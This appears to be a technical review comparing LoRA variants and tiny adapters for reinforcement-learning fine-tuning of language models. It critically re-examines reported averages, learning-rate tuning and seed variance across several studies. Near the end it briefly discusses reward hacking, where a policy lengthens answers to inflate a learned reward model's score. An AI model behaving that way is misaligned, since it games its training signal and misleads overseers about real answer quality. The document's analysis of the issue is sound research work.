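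Those win rates come from the same preference model that supplies the reward, and it predicts human choices only modestly well. A 98% win rate is therefore a better sign of successful optimization than of human approval. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing RLHF policies with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. The tutorial does not include human judgments of the final policy or a fully fine-tuned policy for comparison.

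## Twelve adapter methods compared, and how few trained weights are enough

In the Thinking Machines experiments, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Three months later, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found that training a rank-1 adapter did not improve their model at mathematics. They recommended that researchers stop using ordinary LoRA for this kind of training. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got most of the benefit of full fine-tuning with 13 trained weights.

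These results conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and started from a model with little room to improve, while Morris and colleagues tuned the rate for each adapter size and started from models with much more room. All the experiments used a program to check mathematical answers, so they provide little direct evidence about human preferences.

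### The benchmark

Yin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to write long solutions by imitating a much larger one. They used about 17,400 mathematics problems and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Each run lasted 1,024 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and no KL penalty, and the standard rank was 32.

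Several of the methods depend on singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along one direction u. The pieces with the largest σ give the matrix's principal directions.

The table shows the average the paper reports for each method, followed by the author's plain mean of the six test scores behind it.

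| Method | How it changes LoRA | Reported average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | – | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | – | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | Trains the length of each column of W separately and uses LoRA to change its direction | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| AdaLoRA | Uses three matrices, as in a singular value decomposition, and gives more rank to the layers that matter most | 44.2 | 38.1 |
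| LoRA+ | Gives B a higher learning rate than A | 43.9 | 38.0 |
| MiSS | Trains one small matrix and repeats it to cover the large one | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| LoRA-FA | Freezes A and trains only B | 43.0 | 36.9 |
| rsLoRA | Divides the adapter's output by √r instead of r | 42.3 | 36.2 |
| LayerNorm tuning | Trains only the model's normalization layers | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| VeRA | Freezes random A and B and trains two vectors that rescale them | 40.7 | 34.9 |
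| IA³ | Trains vectors that rescale the model's internal outputs | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| MiLoRA | Starts the adapter from the weakest pieces of W | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | Starts the adapter from the strongest pieces of W | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The paper doesn't explain how it calculated its averages. They are about six points above the plain mean for most of the trained models, but only about four points above it for the untrained model. Using the plain mean instead hardly changes the ranking of the methods, but it makes the gains from training seem smaller. By that measure, rank-32 LoRA gained nothing and full fine-tuning gained 2.2 points.

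DoRA's lead over full fine-tuning also depends on very few problems. Four of the six tests are competitions with 30 or 40 problems each, and the lead comes from three of them. DoRA was 1.0 point ahead on MATH-500 and 2.3 points behind on Minerva, the two larger tests. When Yin and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark on a 7-billion-weight model, DoRA averaged 55.0 and LoRA 54.8, while MiSS fell behind LoRA at 53.4. They did not fully fine-tune the larger model.

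They concluded from the poor result at rank 1 that this kind of training needs a minimum adapter capacity. Their scores at ranks 1, 8, 16 and 32 were 40.5, 42.3, 43.9 and 42.5. But replacing DAPO with GRPO at rank 32 also lowered the score to 40.5, a drop they treated as insignificant.

Capacity doesn't explain the other low scores well either. The paper reports that 1.55% of the weights were trained at rank 32 and 0.0015% at rank 1, but the share should be proportional to the rank, which would make it about 0.05% at rank 1. LayerNorm tuning trained less than 0.05% of the weights and scored higher than rank 1. IA³ ended 18 points below the untrained model. An adapter with very little capacity should leave the model's score roughly unchanged, so a drop that large suggests that training went wrong.

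### What tuning and chance can explain

Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA, so a single rate is unlikely to suit both. Yin and colleagues also tried lower rates for LoRA, but none above 10⁻⁵.

*Learning Rate Matters* compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the best mathematics scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. On larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, LoRA scored within about two points of each of the four variants tested. The researchers also checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Many published improvements may therefore come from a rate that happened to suit the new method.

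Chance is a likelier explanation than learning rate for DoRA's four-point lead over LoRA in the benchmark. In the supervised experiments, the two methods worked best at nearly the same learning rates and had similar scores at most others.

*Structure Over Scale* shows how much chance can affect results. With one random seed, DoRA beat full fine-tuning by 6.7 points on hard mathematics problems. Over three seeds, its average lead was only 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 10.9 points for DoRA and 7.6 for full fine-tuning. The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, claims that adapters such as DoRA consistently outperform full fine-tuning, but the full paper claims only that they are competitive.

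### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

PiSSA's score of 0.2 is too low to be due to chance. Yin and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between PiSSA's starting point and how reinforcement learning changes a model. Their explanation draws on two earlier studies of fully fine-tuned models.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. Runs with different seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict.

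Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, traced part of this sparsity to rounding. The usual 16-bit format stores about three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so storing the weight rounds away any change smaller than half that gap. Many weights that look untouched have received changes too small to record. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity vanished.

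Zhu and colleagues identified the entries of each weight matrix that contribute most to its principal directions. They found that reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict, and changed weights close to zero more often. Supervised fine-tuning disturbed the principal directions much more. The researchers propose that this happens because reinforcement learning keeps each new policy close to the last one, which favors changes in directions that affect the model's behavior less.

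They tested this by training only some of the weights. Training the half most important to the principal directions gave the worst results. Training the remaining weights together with the small ones, about 70% of the model, came close to full fine-tuning.

A change to only a few weights can still have a high rank. If training altered every entry on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it would change 0.02% of the entries, but the change would have a rank of 4,096. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the actual changes were nearly full-rank, so LoRA cannot reproduce them.

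A small adapter may not need to reproduce the weight changes made by reinforcement learning, because different weight changes can have the same effect on a model's answers. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained rank-32 attention adapters to imitate models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Trained on just 100 problems, the adapters matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics tests in all four cases. A small adapter can therefore store what these models learned from reinforcement learning, though this experiment doesn't establish that reinforcement learning would find the same adapter by itself.

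### Why PiSSA collapsed

PiSSA initializes the adapter with the r largest singular components of the weight matrix W and freezes the rest. Yin and colleagues argue that this forces updates into the principal directions, which reinforcement learning normally avoids, and causes training to break down.

MiLoRA is a problem for this account because it starts from the weakest pieces and should therefore suit reinforcement learning, yet it also failed, scoring 18.0. Yin and colleagues suggest that its starting matrices were too close to zero to keep its updates in the weakest directions, so the gradient pulled them back toward the principal ones. They found a spike along the principal directions in its final weight changes.

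Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, offer a better-tested explanation. (This is a different group from the one that compared reward-model ensembles.) They argue that PiSSA's steps are too large. PiSSA divides each strength σ between its two matrices, so that

B = U√Σ and A = √Σ Vᵀ

where U and V hold the r principal directions and Σ their strengths. With G for the gradient of W and η for the learning rate, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weight matrix by approximately

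−η · ( G V Σ Vᵀ + U Σ Uᵀ G )

Σ appears in both terms, so a direction with a strength of 50 moves 50 times as far as it would without the scaling. Adam evens out gradient sizes, which would reduce the factor to roughly the square root of the strength. Large steps can move the policy outside the range where its training signal is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same 1.5-billion-weight model and training problems that Yin and colleagues used. They built a version that kept PiSSA's principal directions but removed the strengths and set B to zero, as in ordinary LoRA. It averaged 65.0, compared with 62.4 for LoRA, 51.7 for MiLoRA and 4.6 for PiSSA. The 2.6-point lead over LoRA is smaller than the standard deviation of LoRA's scores between seeds, which was 3.0. The recovery from 4.6 matters much more, because it shows that an adapter can start in the principal directions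 and still learn.

(These averages are not comparable with the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues' AIME scores are all consistent with whole numbers of solved problems averaged over three seeds, so they probably count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.)

The directions still made some difference. When B also started from the principal directions, but without the strengths, the collapse came later and was weaker. The same change nearly eliminated MiLoRA's instability. Lowering the learning rate during training also brought MiLoRA close to ordinary LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in the run.

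Supervised experiments also suggest that step size was a problem for PiSSA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, PiSSA's loss was about ten times as sharply curved as LoRA's at the start of training on the smallest model, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. At its best rate, PiSSA performed about as well as the other methods. Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates for PiSSA in reinforcement learning, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Training collapsed early at the higher rates, and PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA at any of them. The benchmark's single rate was therefore probably too high for PiSSA, although PiSSA might only have matched LoRA at a lower rate.

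### An adapter with 13 trained weights

Ordinary LoRA cannot become very small, because even at rank 1 each adapted matrix needs a full column and a full row. On Qwen2.5-7B, that comes to about 2.5 million weights. Morris and colleagues reduced the number in three steps:

1. They took the strongest pieces of each weight matrix, froze the directions and strengths, and trained only a small r by r matrix R between them. This method, called LoRA-XS, needs r² trained weights per matrix, whatever the matrix's size.
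2. They replaced R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, and trained only the multipliers v.
3. They let many weight matrices share the same multipliers.

The resulting method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ( v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u )Vᵀ

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in total. With one multiplier for every 16 matrices, there are 13 weights to train, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. If all the matrices share one multiplier, there is only one weight to train.

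The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO training. Where a column has two counts, the second is for the 3-billion-weight model, which has more layers.

| Model | No training | 13 or 16 weights | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | 100,352 or 129,024 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
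| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

On the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, training 13 weights achieved about two-thirds of full fine-tuning's improvement, and training 196 achieved 87%. On the smaller Instruct model, training 16 weights achieved only 29% of the improvement. Across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained weights to come close to full fine-tuning. The mathematics model needed more trained weights than the Instruct model of the same size. The scores for full fine-tuning and the untrained models come from another group's paper, so small gaps may reflect differences in training or testing.

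The paper's best-known result is that training just 13 weights brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, a gain of 15 points, but the results table lists it as 88.2%, a gain of about 3. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A change in the prompt or the required answer format could account for it, in which case part of the larger gain may come from learning the format.

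Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. Llama models improved much less, and barely at all with fewer than five trained weights. They generally needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, a concern that also led Thinking Machines to use Llama for its first experiments.

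Supervised training did much worse with so few weights. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 trained weights and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues explain the gap partly by the small amount of information in a reward, and partly by how well each method separates useful features from accidental ones. A worked solution contains the reasoning a model needs, but also one person's wording and layout, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem. Features that help it reach the right answer are associated with higher rewards, while the effects of accidental features tend to cancel out.

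The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the model did not write the solutions used for supervised training. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers would remove much of the unfamiliar wording and might require training fewer weights.

TinyLoRA's success supports the view that step size caused much of PiSSA's trouble. TinyLoRA makes all its changes within the strongest directions of each matrix, where reinforcement learning is supposed to fail, and includes the strengths Σ. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and chose the one with the best average over three seeds.

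Going from millions of trained weights to 13 saves almost no training memory, because the frozen model takes up most of it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen model takes 15 GB, while a rank-1 adapter takes about 40 MB with its gradients and optimizer state. The tiny adapters are mainly useful for storing many versions of a model or sending updates over a slow connection.

### Searching without gradients

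Training so few weights also makes it practical to do without gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization. Their program tries a set of values for the multipliers, measures how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next values.

They compared the two approaches in 2,098 training runs on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. With up to four trained weights, the search equaled or beat GRPO overall and used about 30% as much training compute. Its clearest leads were on Qwen2.5-7B, where with two weights it scored 4.9 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K and 4.8 points higher on MATH-500. On the general Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, the differences on those tests were at most 0.2 points.

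The search uses no more memory than ordinary use of the model, because it never runs a backward pass. But it works only when there are very few weights to adjust, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added weight.

### When a higher rank makes training fail

A higher rank than necessary can hurt accuracy. In the *Structure Over Scale* experiments described earlier, accuracy collapsed between ranks 64 and 128, and a second random seed gave the same pattern where the researchers repeated the test. Rank 64 worked at a batch size of 64 but failed at a batch size of 128, while rank 256 failed at every batch size.

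The batch size seems to count responses, not problems. With eight responses to each of 5,399 problems, one pass in batches of 64 takes about 675 updates, which matches the 674 in the paper. Each update therefore used only eight problems, so the gradients would have been noisy. Sampling 16 responses per problem did not solve this, and rank 256 still reached only 6.6%.

The conference abstract attributes the collapse to solutions that earn rewards without coherent reasoning. The training records don't fit that explanation well. At the largest batch size, the high-rank runs stayed near zero throughout, so they weren't finding another way to get correct answers.

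The full paper uses effective rank to measure how widely each adapter spread its changes across directions. Effective rank equals r if r directions change equally and is lower if a few dominate. It was 4.7 for the rank-8 adapter, 13.8 for the rank-64 adapter and 18.0 for the rank-256 adapter, so high-rank LoRA used only a small part of its nominal rank. This underuse can't fully explain the collapse, because the rank-256 adapter failed despite spreading its changes more widely than the rank-64 adapter, which worked.

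DoRA did not collapse at any rank tested, but the highest was 64. QuanTA, which builds a high-rank change from several small linked arrays, kept working at larger batch sizes. At a batch size of 256, it reached 65.8% accuracy, more than three times that of rank-8 LoRA. The structure of an adapter can therefore affect stability, at least under these settings. Because every rank used the same learning rate, it isn't clear whether high-rank LoRA needs a different structure or just a lower rate.

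In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti also found that the effect of rank varied between models. They trained five small models with GRPO, each for at most 24 hours on a single GPU, at ranks 8, 64 and 256. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already been through reinforcement learning, improved most at rank 256, where its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. Two other models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, got worse at high ranks and changed little at low ones.

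Their final tests also probably contain an error. For two of the five models, all nine scores after training are within 0.1 points of the scores before training. Random sampling alone would normally cause larger differences, so the researchers may have tested those models without their adapters.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting models | Length of training | Learning rate | Random seeds |
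|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Distilled reasoning models, 1.5B and 7B | 1,024 steps (1.5B), 8,192 steps (7B) | The same for every method | One result per method |
| Morris and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5 models, 3B and 7B | Three passes through the data | Best of seven for each adapter size | Three, averaged to choose the rate |
| *Structure Over Scale* | Mainly the Qwen3-8B base model | 674 steps | The same for every rank | One for most settings, up to three for some |
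| Zhang and colleagues | Distilled reasoning model, 1.5B | 500 steps | Decreasing during training | Several |

The studies differ most clearly in how they tuned the learning rate. Thinking Machines and Morris et al. searched for a good rate at each adapter size and found that very small adapters worked. The studies in which rank 1 fell short or high ranks collapsed used the same rate across sizes. *Structure Over Scale* is a partial exception, because its shared rate suited rank 1 well.

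The starting model probably matters too. Full fine-tuning improved the distilled model in Yin and colleagues' benchmark by 4.4 points on the reported average, but it improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 14.9 points in Morris and colleagues' table. If tiny adapters work mainly by changing style, they should help most when a model hasn't yet learned to write long solutions. The distilled model had already learned this, so further improvement may have required more than a change of style. One could test this by training the distilled model with TinyLoRA, using a separate learning rate for each adapter size. Kulkarni and colleagues experimented with ten models, but none was a distilled reasoning model.

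For a new project, the evidence favors using ordinary LoRA at a moderate rank and tuning the learning rate first. DoRA is a reasonable second choice, but confirming its advantage over LoRA requires runs with several random seeds. PiSSA and MiLoRA performed worse than LoRA in most of these reinforcement learning tests and showed no clear benefit in the rest.

### What may carry over to human preferences

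The studies of weight changes come closest to RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse changes under PPO and DPO as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues examined two Llama-3-8B models trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with SimPO. In both, the weight changes avoided the principal directions, much as they did in the models trained on checked answers. But these were existing models trained without adapters, so the results don't show which adapter would work best for learning preferences.

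The 13-weight result is one more reason to doubt that a small adapter would prevent reward hacking, such as writing longer answers to get a higher score from a reward model. When the reward comes from checking mathematical answers, extra length raises it only by leading to more correct answers, whereas a learned reward can rise with length even if the answers are no better.

Training on preferences may also require changes that training on mathematics does not. A policy might have to become more concise on simple questions, more careful on medical ones and less willing to answer dangerous ones. A single multiplier shared by all the adapted matrices moves each one along a fixed path, so it may not be able to make these changes separately. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other fields, such as science or creative writing.

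Gradient-free search might eventually let people judge a policy directly, without a reward model. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Kulkarni and colleagues' search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 responses on average, when the model gave its single most likely answer in both training and testing. People could rate that many responses, but their ratings would be noisier than scores from checking answers, and nobody tried this in these studies.

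PiSSA and MiLoRA have the further drawback in RLHF that switching the adapter off leaves a damaged model instead of the original, because both methods subtract the adapter's starting value from the frozen weights. A system like Hydra would have to keep a copy of the starting adapter to recover the reference model. LoRA and DoRA avoid this because they leave the original weights intact.
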